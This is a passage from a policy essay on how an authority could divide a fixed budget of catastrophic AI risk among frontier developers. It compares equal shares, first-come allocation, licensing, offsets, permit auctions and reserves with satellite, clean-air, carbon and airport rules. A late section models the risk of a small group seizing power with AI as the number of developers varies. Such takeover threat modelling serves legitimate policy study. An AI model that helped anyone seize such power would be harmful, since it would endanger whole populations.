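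The guide also has a version for accidents and malicious use, called a risk constraint, which is closer to the AI case. It limits the combined probability that an unintended event exposes someone and that the resulting dose harms them. The IAEA acknowledges that estimates of these probabilities can be very uncertain and says one generic value for all sources is often enough. Equal shares could be defended on the same ground, since the authority may know too little to justify anything more precise.

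### How satellite regulators settled on 3.5 systems

A geostationary satellite stays above the same point on the equator, so a rooftop dish can stay pointed at it. Other satellites, such as those SpaceX uses for broadband, move across the sky and can interfere with the dish's reception. In 2000, governments meeting at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) limited the interference from each system of moving satellites and from all such systems combined. They derived the limit for each system from the combined limit by assuming a maximum effective number of 3.5 systems, according to the ITU's *Resolution 76 (Rev.WRC-23)* (2023). If interference added up, each system could cause about 29% of the permitted total, and four systems at their limits would exceed that total by about 14%.

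Interference doesn't simply add up, because the systems fly in different orbits. The ITU therefore holds that the total isn't directly related to the number of systems. Similarly, AI developers with the same flaws can create less total risk than developers with different ones. The ITU also expected the number of systems to remain small.

If the total goes over the limit, the governments responsible have to act quickly to bring it back down. They are supposed to meet regularly and share the allowance "fairly", but the resolution has no formula for a fair share. In 2023 the ITU was still asking for agreed methods for calculating the total and for adjusting the systems to keep it within the limit, preferably by July 2027.

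The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates satellite communications in the United States, abandoned the old limits there this spring. Under the FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), operators negotiate with one another over interference. If they can't agree, a moving system may reduce the average data rate of a typical geostationary link by up to 3% and make the link unavailable for up to an extra 0.1% of the time. The FCC declined to limit the total interference from all moving systems. It found no technical basis for a limit, observed that nobody had worked out how to apply the international one in more than 25 years, and argued that restricting newcomers over interference that might never arise would harm competition.

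In effect, the FCC replaced a limit on the total with a limit per company. If ten systems each used their full 3%, a geostationary link could lose about a quarter of its data rate. The agency would call this an unrealistic worst case, and it may be right. It can also revise the limit later, because operators can measure interference and reduce their satellites' power. That makes waiting to see what happens a reasonable policy for television signals, but a poor one for engineered pandemics, whose harm can't be reversed that way.

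The FCC objected mainly to the old limits' outdated assumptions, rather than to the figure of 3.5. The limits assumed satellite designs from the 1990s and, in its view, protected geostationary satellites far more than necessary. It expects the same number of moving satellites could carry two to eight times as much data under the new rules. FCC notes show that those figures come from SpaceX and Amazon, which had both already obtained waivers from the old limits. Trusty (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, observed that few people could have anticipated the scale of the satellite industry three decades later. Shares for AI developers would also rest on assumptions about models and safeguards that could be out of date within a year or two.

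The international limits still apply elsewhere. A 2023 conference asked for technical studies of them to inform the next conference in 2027, though "without any regulatory consequences". In April, the United States contributed *Proposed updates to technical studies in response to WRC-23 minutes* (ITU, 2026). A country may allow more interference on its own territory, as long as the satellites respect the limits over its neighbours. It can't make the same choice about AI catastrophes, because it can't confine them to its own territory.

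### The argument for equal shares

The case for dividing the budget equally every time a developer arrives rests on four premises:

1. The budget doesn't grow when a developer arrives.
2. A newcomer has as good a claim to a share as the developers that came before it.
3. Developers don't differ in any way that entitles one to a larger share than another.
4. Each developer can reduce its risk to its new share, and the authority can check that it has.

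By definition, a fixed budget doesn't grow, so anyone who rejects that premise is arguing for a larger budget rather than a different way of dividing it.

Incumbents will dispute the newcomer's equal claim. They may have spent billions on a model that met the old limit, and a cut could make that investment worthless. But they never owned the public's tolerance for risk, and arriving early is a weak reason to keep more of it. The FCC took a similar view when it refused to delay its new rules for geostationary operators, whether through grandfathering or a transition of up to 18 years. It also held that filing an application does not alone create a vested right. However, it believed that existing services would suffer no unacceptable interference, whereas an AI developer whose share shrinks loses something. The IAEA is more accommodating and lets each country decide how new safety standards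 apply to facilities built under older ones.

Existing developers' reliance on the old limit seems to justify giving them fair warning, but not a permanently higher limit. A warning period also uses some of the risk budget. If a fifth developer starts at 0.20% while the other four have six months to come down from 0.25%, the total is 1.2% for those six months and averages 1.1% over the year. The authority could make the newcomer wait, or require a total of 0.975% in each of the next four years to bring the five-year average to 1%. The radiation limit allows this kind of averaging over five years, but only in special circumstances.

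The premise that developers don't differ in relevant ways is doubtful. Suppose one company has 500 million users and another has 5 million. With equal shares, the larger company's risk per user has to be a hundred times lower. This is a serious objection to equal shares for accidents that become more likely with use. It matters much less for misuse, because attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, however few customers it has. Shares in proportion to users would also reward whoever grew fastest and give no share to a newcomer with no users.

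Benefits differ too. A company whose model finds new drugs may deserve a larger share of the risk limit than one whose model writes advertisements, but an authority that tried to reward benefits would have to compare them, and every company would exaggerate its own. The costs of reducing risk are easier to compare. If one developer can cut its risk by 0.05 points for $10 million and another needs $1 billion, requiring equal cuts is wasteful unless they can trade shares.

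Equal division also depends on what counts as one developer. If there are five developers at 0.20% each and one splits itself into five subsidiaries, the number of developers rises to nine and each share falls to 0.11%. The subsidiaries together then hold 0.56%, while the other four companies each lose almost half their share. If two of the original five merge instead, their combined allowance falls from 0.40% to 0.25%, even if merging would let them pool their best safeguards.

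The authority could treat companies under common ownership as one developer, but companies can also share models, staff or investors without a common owner. Satellite regulators have had the same problem. The ITU notes that some satellite systems use several filings, sometimes submitted by more than one government, and warns against misapplying limits meant for a single system.

The weakest premise is that developers can reduce their risk to their new shares and prove that they have. Koessler and colleagues call current AI risk estimates "highly unreliable". If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, a developer assessed at 0.20% might really pose a risk of anywhere from about 0.07% to 0.60%. Experience won't show whether a developer has reduced its risk either, because a 0.25% yearly risk means one catastrophe in 400 years on average and a 0.20% risk means one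 in 500.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe how a developer might try to prove that it meets a limit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. In their example, the developer has to show that the system's chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million a year. A 0.20% share is 20,000 times larger than that limit, but this doesn't make a cut from 0.25% to 0.20% any easier to demonstrate. Buhl and colleagues warn that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with significantly more dangerous capabilities.

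Their sample safety case also expires once the system has improved by more than a set margin, and the developer must then write a new one. Re-dividing the risk limit equally whenever a developer joins would add another reason for expiry. If there were ten developers at the frontier and an eleventh arrived, all ten existing safety cases would go out of date at once, even though each developer's share would fall only from 0.10% to 0.09%, a difference no reviewer could detect.

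An authority could reduce this problem by changing shares rarely and in large steps. For example, it could set each share at 0.125% until a ninth developer arrives, and then at 0.0625% until a seventeenth does. The total would stay within 1%, and each change would halve every developer's share. A developer is more likely to be able to show that it has halved its risk, perhaps by removing a dangerous capability or restricting a model to vetted customers. Even that reduction may be smaller than the error in the estimate, so the authority would have to judge the precautions themselves as well as the developer's estimate of their effect.

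## Refusing new entrants

If existing developers can't cut their risk quickly, or can't prove that they have, an authority can leave their shares unchanged and refuse newcomers. It can do this in several ways, which differ a lot in whom they benefit. The AI risk figures below are illustrative.

Under first-come allocation, the authority hands out shares in order of arrival until none remain. In the running example of a 1% annual limit, four developers hold 0.25% each and the fifth gets nothing. A cap of four developers also keeps the fifth out, but it doesn't depend on how much risk each developer adds. If each incumbent adds 0.10%, the cap excludes a newcomer even though the total is 0.6 percentage points below the limit. If each adds 0.40%, the total is 1.6%, which exceeds the limit even though the developers comply with the cap.

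Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it builds or releases a model. If the authority refuses only applicants that fail a safety standard, a fifth developer as careful as the other four gets a licence, and total risk rises from 1% to 1.25%. To hold the total at 1%, the authority would also have to refuse applicants that meet the standard, simply because other companies applied earlier.

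First-come allocation and a cap both favour incumbents, because they create a valuable right that incumbents hold and newcomers can't get. A ban that forbids everyone from building a kind of system creates no such right. It may even hurt incumbents more than newcomers, since incumbents have usually spent the most on getting close to the forbidden system, and rivals can catch up once the leaders have to stop.

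A ban avoids favouring incumbents only if the forbidden systems don't exist yet or have to be switched off. A ban on training models as powerful as today's best would protect incumbents better than any cap if it let them go on selling the models they already have. Similarly, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would stop every builder from constructing new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards, but a company that already owns large data centres would suffer much less than one that has yet to build any.

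### How America rations clean air

The US Clean Air Act contains a working example of first-come allocation. Since 1977 it has limited how much pollution may rise in areas where the air is still fairly clean. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls the permitted rise an increment. It is measured from a baseline, which is roughly the concentration of a pollutant when the first company applies to build a large new source in the area. The baseline plus the increment is the local ceiling, unless the national air quality standard is stricter.

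U.S. Code's *Increments and ceilings* gives these figures for sulphur dioxide, in micrograms per cubic metre:

| Area | Rise in the annual average | Rise in the 24-hour maximum | Rise in the 3-hour maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class I (such as large national parks) | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Class II (most other clean areas) | 20 | 91 | 512 |
| Class III (where a state allows more industry) | 40 | 182 | 700 |

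Companies use up the increment one after another. As the law professor John-Mark Stensvaag explains in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (2006), the first applicant ordinarily has to show only that its emissions fit within the increment. Each later applicant has to work out how much remains and show that its emissions fit within that. Congress gave no rule for choosing between applicants, so the EPA settled on "first-come, first-served", while admitting that this might not be adequate in the long run. The practice seems to have lasted almost everywhere.

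An early applicant can take nearly all of the increment. In 1981 the EPA approved looser pollution limits with a predicted 24-hour impact of 87.3 micrograms in an area where the increment was 91, which left about 4% for later applicants. To prevent this, New York required clearance from a senior official before a project could take more than 25% of the available annual increment or 75% of the available short-term one. If "available" means whatever is left at the time, some of the increment always remains, but each newcomer can take less. For example, the first project in a class II area can take 5 of the 20 micrograms in the annual increment, the second 3.75 and the third about 2.8.

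A later applicant for a pollution permit whose emissions would exceed the limit can install better pollution controls, build somewhere else or persuade an existing plant to pollute less. Otherwise it may not get a permit. An AI developer has fewer options, because moving to another town doesn't change who would die in an engineered pandemic.

The accounting can let total pollution exceed the limit because it counts what existing plants emit, not what their permits allow. In an EPA example, a plant has a permit for 600 tons of sulphur dioxide a year but has recently emitted only 300. When a second plant applies, the agency lets it assume that the first will go on emitting 300, although nothing stops the first from returning to 600. Stensvaag supposes that the full 600 tons would use 16 micrograms of the increment and the 300 tons only 8. With an annual increment of 20, the second plant could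 then get permission for 12. If both plants used their full permits, the total would be 28, or 40% over the limit. An AI authority would run the same risk if it gave a newcomer the unused part of an incumbent's share while the incumbent could still use it later.

Plants that were running before the baseline date have the best position, because their existing pollution is part of the baseline and uses none of the increment. U.S. Code provisions on permits also let a facility that existed on August 7, 1977 skip the class II increment test for an expansion that emits less than 50 tons a year, if it meets certain other conditions.

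But most increases in emissions at old plants do count, just as a new plant's emissions do. An AI authority should treat incumbents' new models the same way. If it stopped only new companies, four incumbents could still use up any amount of risk by continuing to train new models.

A regulator setting a limit on total AI risk should be careful about copying how US air pollution rules treat foreign sources. A state governor can, with the EPA's agreement, leave new sources outside the United States out of the count against the increment, the allowed rise in pollution. This is fair to local factories, which can't control what happens across the border, but it means the air can get dirtier than the increment allows while the official figures stay within it.

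### The argument for closing the frontier

The case for refusing newcomers goes roughly as follows:

1. Existing developers already use the whole risk budget.
2. Another developer would add to the total risk.
3. The authority can't cut existing developers' shares quickly.
4. So the authority has to refuse new developers.

A risk budget can be fully allocated while the actual risk is below the limit. If four developers each hold a 0.25% share of a 1% limit but pose only 0.15%, the actual total is 0.6%, and a fifth developer at 0.25% would fit. Before admitting it, the authority would have to reduce the existing developers' shares, or it would repeat the EPA's mistake with the 600 tons. But AI risk estimates are so rough that the authority would rarely have good reason to trust the 0.15% figure, so on balance it is safer to treat a share as used once a developer holds it.

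The case for refusing new entrants also depends on whether the budget is a yearly allowance or a one-time total. If a one-time total has run out, incumbents have to stop too, because another year of their work adds risk just as a new company's would. Refusing newcomers while incumbents continue makes sense only under a yearly allowance. But that allowance renews every year, so the authority would have to explain why the same four companies should get it again.

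A newcomer that is safer than its rivals can lower the total risk by taking customers from them or by replacing one of them. Suppose four incumbents pose a combined risk of 1% and a newcomer would pose 0.05%. Admitting the newcomer alongside them raises the total to 1.05%, but having it replace an incumbent that poses 0.25% lowers the total to 0.80%. If the authority refuses the newcomer, it avoids adding 0.05 percentage points of risk but gives up the chance to remove 0.20.

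It is hard to know whether the newcomer is safer. It has no record, so its 0.05% estimate rests largely on what it says it will do. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, an incumbent assessed at 0.25% might pose as little as 0.083%, while a newcomer assessed at 0.05% might pose as much as 0.15%. The two ranges stop overlapping only when the newcomer's estimate is below a ninth of the incumbent's, or about 0.028%. That test is probably too strict, since assessing both companies with the same method would produce some of the same errors. Still, the authority should want a large difference before it replaces a developer it knows with an unfamiliar one.

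A refused developer may also move abroad. If it would pose a 0.10% risk under supervision at home but 0.20% in a country with weaker rules, refusing it makes everyone less safe. Its engineers may instead join an incumbent and speed up that company's work. An authority that counts only licensed companies would miss both effects.

The claim that existing shares can't shrink quickly is true of published weights but mostly false of closed models, where the delay comes from disruption to customers and perhaps a court case. Such delays are a good reason to make a newcomer wait until the incumbents have reduced their risk. They would justify excluding the newcomer permanently only if the incumbents could never reduce their risk, and it would be odd to protect the shares of companies that can never reduce a risk of catastrophe.

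The argument supports temporarily refusing new entrants when total risk is at or near the limit, as long as the policy also stops incumbents from releasing riskier models. It doesn't show that the companies already at the frontier should be the ones that stay there.

### Does being first earn a share?

Grandfathering means giving a firm a share because it was already operating. Philosophers have debated it mainly in relation to climate change. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set rich countries' targets as percentages of their past emissions, usually those of 1990, so a country that had polluted more could keep polluting more. Developing countries had no binding targets.

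One defence of grandfathering comes from John Locke's theory of property. Locke thought that someone who works on unowned land can acquire it, provided that "enough, and as good" remains for others. Luc Bovens argues in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011) that early emitters have a somewhat similar claim because they made productive use of the atmosphere when there seemed to be plenty of room, although their claim weakens now that room is scarce.

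A fixed budget makes Locke's condition very hard to meet. Robert Nozick described the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In the running example, the fifth developer finds nothing left, so the fourth was wrong to take the last share. But then the third had left the fourth nothing that it could rightfully take, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. Nozick weakened the condition so that taking something is acceptable if it leaves others no worse off overall. AI incumbents could argue that the benefits of their models meet this weaker condition. But they would have much more to make up for than a farmer who fences a field, because the farmer doesn't normally put everyone else's life at risk. The incumbents' work gives them a claim to the models they built, which is different from a claim to endanger people with those models.

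Carl Knight defends grandfathering on other grounds in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2014). Cutting emissions to any given level is typically a greater burden for people in high-emitting countries, because they have built their lives around high emissions. Knight argues that if justice requires attention to people's burdens, their past emissions can entitle them to emit somewhat more.

This partly carries over to AI. A hospital that has built its records system around one company's model would suffer if that company suddenly had to withdraw it. But the burden would fall on the hospital and its patients, and would fade as they found a replacement. The company's shareholders have a weaker complaint because they took a commercial risk. The disruption is therefore a much stronger reason to cut the company's share of the risk limit gradually, or to help users, than to make that share permanent.

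Incumbents might add that they invested in good faith. This is harder for frontier AI developers to claim than it was for early industrialists, since almost nobody in 1850 knew that burning coal would warm the planet. In 2023, by contrast, the chief executives of three leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Grandfathering also rewards companies for delaying risk reductions if they see it coming. Suppose two developers each pose a 0.40% risk, and one reduces its risk to 0.20% before the authority sets shares in proportion to current risk. The developer that acted early gets half as large a share as its rival. In 1980 the EPA noticed a similar unfairness, in which companies that cleaned up old equipment before the baseline date could lose out compared with those that waited. The agency began to credit the earlier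 reductions, provided that they were legally enforceable. An AI authority could do this too, but only if it could measure a developer's past risk.

### Countries that arrive late

Late-industrialising countries have made the strongest case against grandfathering. *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), by the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, argued that everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions, and that rich countries were using far more than their share. Henry Shue's *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993) added that it would be unfair to ask poor people to give up emissions they need to live on so that rich people could keep their luxuries.

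The objection about past use depends on how long the harm lasts. Much of the carbon dioxide that Britain emitted in the nineteenth century is still warming the planet, but a closed AI model that was switched off last year without causing a catastrophe no longer poses a risk. If the AI risk budget renews each year, early developers have therefore used up little that latecomers need. The analogy with carbon is close if the budget is a single total that never renews, because past risk permanently reduces what is left for latecomers. It is also close for open-weight releases, which can keep adding risk for years.

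The argument from need is harder to apply to AI. A poor country needs energy, which in 1991 mostly meant burning fuel. It may also need AI for medicine or teaching, but it can usually use a model somebody else built, so its claim is more to affordable access than to a frontier developer of its own. A start-up has an even weaker claim, since nobody needs to found an AI company to live. It can fairly complain if the authority prefers a rival merely for arriving earlier, but that complaint is about competition, and a ban covering everyone would remove it.

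Governments have another reason to want their own developers, which is that a foreign supplier can cut them off or spy on them. A promise of access does little to reassure a country that doesn't trust whoever makes it. People in countries without a frontier developer also bear the risk of an engineered pandemic but have had no say in it. This seems a good reason to give their governments a vote on the risk ceiling, even if those countries never build frontier AI.

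Dividing the risk budget equally per person would greatly change the current distribution. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so it would get 0.04 percentage points of a global 1% budget. If five American developers split that equally, each would get 0.008 points. India, with about 18% of the population, would get 0.18 points. The United States would not agree to this. Its refusal wouldn't make the division unfair, but it suggests why countries may find it easier to negotiate a ban than a division.

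### Proposals to restrict who may build

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses licences for releasing frontier models and possibly for developing them. A development licence could require a company to protect its model from theft and assess the risks before training begins. The paper compares this with experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States even for test flights. It argues that licences are warranted only for the most dangerous AI activities, where other approaches seem inadequate, and that requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive.

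They also suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations meet the requirements, and warned that regulation can increase incumbents' power even when regulators have enough expertise. Their licence would test each applicant against safety standards, with no limit on how many could pass. New developers could therefore enter much more easily than under a fixed risk budget, but total risk could grow with every licence.

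A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes close to licensing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to the US Department of Energy for testing before release. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the bill's referral to a Senate committee in September 2025 as the latest action.

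Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, no person or entity could develop or deploy it. The definition covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

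The superintelligence ban itself doesn't favour incumbents. Some researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). They weren't speaking for their employers, so their support is weak evidence of what the companies want.

The bill's temporary pause would be less even-handed. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that it would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. Until then, nobody could train or modify such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. Models already on the market could apparently stay there. A newcomer without one would have nothing comparable to sell until the pause ended, so a long delay in staffing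 the department would benefit incumbents. But incumbents could not improve their models during the pause, and the ban on modification might also hinder safety fixes.

After the pause, the bill would require companies to get a government licence to develop or distribute advanced models and a separate approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill therefore combines a ban for everyone, a freeze that partly protects incumbents and a licence that the government can refuse. It doesn't limit the total risk from approved models.

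The House and Senate versions were still in committee in November 2026. The Los Angeles Times said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump could also veto the bill. In June he signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Standard reports that his administration has ruled out mandatory licensing.

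The most restrictive proposal, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), would allow only an international consortium to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people at most intellectual tasks. Everyone else would face a cap on the computation used to train a model, initially 10^24 operations, or about the level of the original ChatGPT. Companies below the cap but above a lower danger threshold would have to prove that their systems kept the risk of extinction acceptably low. Miotti admits that experts don't know how to prove this, so the danger threshold could be the limit in practice.

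This proposal would allow only one developer to exceed its compute limit. That developer would be a consortium, which does not currently exist, rather than an established company, and today's leading companies would lose the most. By April 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the proposed limit. The consortium would have to decide what happens to such models. If their owners could keep them, a rule meant to end the race between companies would leave the current leaders with models that no competitor could legally match.

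### Would fewer developers be safer?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected to this approach in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that licensing protects the public only if it keeps people without a licence from getting dangerous models, which becomes harder as training gets cheaper. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the market, so that more products would depend on a few models and share their flaws. They preferred to strengthen defences where attacks happen, for example by making software and email systems more secure.

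Their objection is strong against a licence meant to keep a fixed level of capability scarce forever. But a licence at the frontier could delay the spread of new capabilities by a few months, and that delay would help defenders more against hacking than against biological weapons. The licence would not stop a foreign developer that ignored it.

The point about shared flaws is more ambiguous. As with other common-cause failures, there might be fewer catastrophes but more victims in each. Users would also have fewer alternatives while the developer fixed the flaw.

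A single project would also have to be much more careful than the companies it replaced. In the earlier example of extreme risk, going from four developers to one working at the same pace only reduces the chance of catastrophe from about 90% to 72%, because the remaining developer still has just a 10% chance of aligning its system. If a project without rivals could take its time and raise that chance to 90%, the risk would fall to 8%. Most of the total reduction comes from the extra care, not from having fewer developers.

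In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought tentatively concluded that merging Western projects was a bad idea. A merger would stop Western companies from racing one another, but it could intensify the race with China. A single project might be easier to protect from spies, or it might attract more determined ones. Forethought found the effect on power clearer. Companies and the government can limit one another when there are several projects, but a single project would give whoever controlled it an enormous advantage over everyone else. An international consortium of the kind Miotti proposes would partly address this worry by spreading control among several governments, but only if no single country could take it over.

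Concentration of power can be part of a risk budget if the budget's definition of catastrophe includes a small group using AI to seize control of a country. Suppose each developer adds 0.1% a year through accidents and misuse. Suppose also that the chance of such a takeover is 0.9% with one developer and falls in proportion to the number of developers, because rivals can resist. With *N* developers, the approximate total is

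0.1% × *N* + 0.9%/*N*

Total risk is 1.0% with one developer, 0.6% with three and 1.0% again with nine. An authority with a 1% limit could allow any number from one to nine, but three would be safest. If there were one developer, it should welcome a second, but if there were three, it should probably refuse a fourth.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and takeover risk may not fall as the example assumes, because more developers also means more people who could attempt a takeover. But the example shows that the result depends heavily on which risks the authority counts. If it leaves out seizures of power, the formula loses its second term, and a single developer will always look safest.

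## Letting newcomers buy a share or reserving one for them

A newcomer could also buy a share of the risk budget, or the authority could reserve one for it. Pollution regulators and airports have used both approaches for decades. The AI risk figures and permit prices below are illustrative.

Suppose four developers each hold 0.25 percentage points of the 1% budget, and a fifth wants 0.20. The authority could require the newcomer to buy an offset, which means paying incumbents to cut their own risk by at least as much as the newcomer will add. Or it could divide the budget into 100 permits that developers can sell to one another, each allowing a risk of 0.01% a year. It could give these permits to incumbents for free or auction them all every year. It could also reserve some for companies that haven't arrived yet.

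| Device (illustrative) | What the fifth developer does | Who bears the cost | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset at 1.1 to 1 | Pays incumbents to cut 0.22 points | The newcomer, which pays its rivals | 1% | 0.98% |
| Permits given free to incumbents | Buys 20 permits from incumbents | The newcomer, which pays its rivals | 1% | 1% |
| Auction of all permits | Wins 20 permits | Every developer, which pays the public | 1% | 1% |
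| Reserve of 20 permits | Receives them free | Incumbents, which start with 20 permits each instead of 25 | 0.80% | 1% |

Each method keeps total risk within 1% on paper, but they differ in who receives the money. If a permit costs $5 million a year, the newcomer needs $100 million a year for its 20 permits. If its rivals received their permits free, that money goes to them. Under an auction, all the developers pay, and the public receives $500 million a year.

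Free permits favour incumbents because an incumbent can stay in business without buying any, while a newcomer has to find $100 million a year before it has any customers. They don't favour incumbents in the decision to add a little more risk, because an incumbent that uses a permit gives up the $5 million it could have sold it for.

Selling risk permits also has an advantage over selling a fixed number of licences. A licence goes to whichever company expects the most profit, however dangerous that company is. With risk permits, a developer that poses a 0.10% risk needs 10 permits and pays $75 million less a year than one that poses a 0.25% risk.

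### Paying incumbents to cut back

American law requires offsets in areas where the air fails national standards. A company that wants to build a large plant there, or greatly expand one, must secure cuts in the same pollutant, usually from nearby plants. According to EPA's *Nonattainment NSR Basic Information*, offsets are meant to let an area move towards clean air while allowing some industrial growth.

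The newcomer has to remove more pollution than it adds. For the chemicals that form ozone, the U.S. Code's *Plan submissions and requirements* sets the ratio at 1.1 tons removed per ton added in areas with the mildest ozone problem, rising through 1.15, 1.2 and 1.3 to 1.5 in the worst areas. At 1.5 to 1, the fifth AI developer would have to secure a cut of 0.30 percentage points to add 0.20, and the total would fall to 0.90%.

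In the two most polluted classes of area, the ratio drops to 1.2 if the state makes every large existing plant use the best available pollution controls. An AI authority could likewise lower the ratio for newcomers once incumbents have adopted the best safeguards. Otherwise newcomers pay for improvements that the authority should arguably have required of incumbents anyway.

The law also counts only reductions in what a plant actually emits, not in what its permit allows, and excludes reductions it already requires. This makes an offset stricter than an ordinary permit sale. Suppose an incumbent holds permits for a 0.25% risk but poses only a 0.15% risk. It could sell its ten spare permits without changing anything it does, and the newcomer would then add 0.10 percentage points of actual risk. Under an offset rule, the incumbent would have to reduce the risk it actually poses before it could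 sell anything.

An AI authority would also have to decide when a newcomer needs its offset. Szabo (2026), in *Guidance on Clean Air Act Nonattainment New Source Review Emissions Offsets*, told the EPA's regional officials that a company may get its building permit before it has found its offsets, as long as the plant can't start operating without them. The agency's 1994 guidance had generally advised against this, partly because it would be hard to stop a plant that was ready to run. That worry applies even more to AI, because a start-up that has spent a billion dollars on training would press hard for permission to release its model. Training and testing also carry risks of their own, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. An AI authority should require the offset before the dangerous part of development, not just before release.

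Offsets have let newcomers in, but they can be expensive. Since 1977 the law has prohibited net increases in pollution from large plants in these areas, so new plants couldn't have opened without offsets. Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Is Air Pollution Regulation Too Lenient?*, studied 42 local offset markets and found that buyers can spend millions of dollars on offsets. Prices rose by 5% to 8% a year after inflation, which doubles them every 9 to 14 years. In Los Angeles, earlier newcomers had used up most of the cheap reductions. In Houston, new refineries and chemical plants pushed the price for one group of pollutants from under $1,000 a ton before 2010 to over $10,000. A sixth or seventh AI developer could find that its predecessors had already paid for all the easy safety improvements.

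High offset prices don't show that the rule is too strict. Shapiro and Walker estimate that in most markets the benefits of removing a ton of pollution, mainly to health, are more than ten times the offset price, but for one group of pollutants in Houston they were only about half the price. Shapiro and Walker also count expansions of existing plants as entry, so their data can't show how much new companies gained.

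A newcomer also has to find a seller, negotiate and satisfy the regulator. Robinson, in *Transaction Costs of Emissions Offsets*, studied a different kind of offset in California's carbon market and found that many firms never bought any, even though doing so would have saved them money. The main obstacle was a fixed cost, estimated at $37,000 to $56,000 for the median firm. That amount is trivial for a frontier developer, but proving a reduction in catastrophic risk would cost far more than counting tons of carbon.

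### The sulphur dioxide auctions

America's acid rain programme gave pollution allowances to existing power plants but none to new ones. To give newcomers somewhere to buy them, Congress required the EPA to hold back about 2.8% of the allowances each year and auction them. According to the EPA's *SO2 Allowance Auctions*, the proceeds went to the plants that gave up the allowances. New plants therefore had to pay for their pollution, while older plants polluted largely for free and also received the money new plants spent at auction.

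In 2008 an allowance to emit one ton of sulfur dioxide that year cost $389.91 on average, according to Reuters' *EPA auctions SO2 allowances for $65.8 mln* (2008). A new plant that emitted 1,000 tons a year would have paid about $390,000 a year at that price. Allowances that could first be used in 2015 cost only $136.14, so a company planning a plant could cover its future emissions for much less by buying early.

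There isn't much evidence that the auctions helped new plants. Anyone could bid, and a JP Morgan energy company was one of the two biggest winners of future allowances in 2009, according to Environmental Protection's *Agency Posts Acid Rain Auction Results Online* (2009). Then the price collapsed, largely because other pollution rules and cheap natural gas had cut emissions far below the cap. The 2021 auction cleared at one cent and raised $2,877, and EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026) reports that nobody bid that year. A limit that nobody is close to reaching doesn't restrain anyone, including newcomers.

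The share for sale was also small. If an AI authority held back 2.8% of the 1% budget, it would have 0.028 percentage points to auction, about a seventh of what the fifth developer wants. That developer would have to buy the rest from incumbents.

### Reserves in the carbon market and at airports

The European Union's carbon market had a larger reserve. For 2013 to 2020, the EU set aside 5% of all allowances for new entrants, within the overall cap, so their arrival couldn't raise total emissions. It used 300 million of these allowances to fund carbon capture and renewable energy projects. Existing factories that expanded significantly could also draw on the reserve. Some of the remaining allowances still went unused, so the reserve seems to have been large enough for newcomers, though many industries were growing slowly in those years.

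A reserve of five per cent of the AI budget would be 0.05 points, only a quarter of the fifth developer's share. One more factory makes little difference to a carbon market that covers thousands, but a fifth frontier developer needs a fifth of the whole AI budget. A useful AI reserve therefore has to be large, and incumbents will ask to borrow it while it is unused. If the authority agrees, it will have to make them cut their risk when the newcomer arrives, which the reserve was meant to avoid.

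The EU's airport rules create a reserve from what incumbents give up. Under Regulation 95/93, an airline that uses a take-off or landing slot at least 80% of the time can keep it for the next equivalent season. Unused and newly created slots go into a pool, and new entrants get first claim on half of it. At a full airport, though, the pool is nearly empty. If AI incumbents gave up only 0.04 points in total, newcomers would have priority for 0.02 under the same rule, a tenth of what the fifth developer wants.

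The rule also keeps newcomers small. An airline generally counts as a new entrant only if it would hold fewer than five slots at the airport that day. A return flight uses two slots, so the airline loses its priority at about two return flights a day, long before it can compete with the airport's main airline. In 2011 the European Commission proposed a broader definition, partly because the existing one spread slots among many airlines that couldn't offer a viable alternative to the dominant airline. An AI authority could make the same mistake by giving ten start-ups 0.02% each when a competitive model needs 0.20%.

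### Permits for training compute

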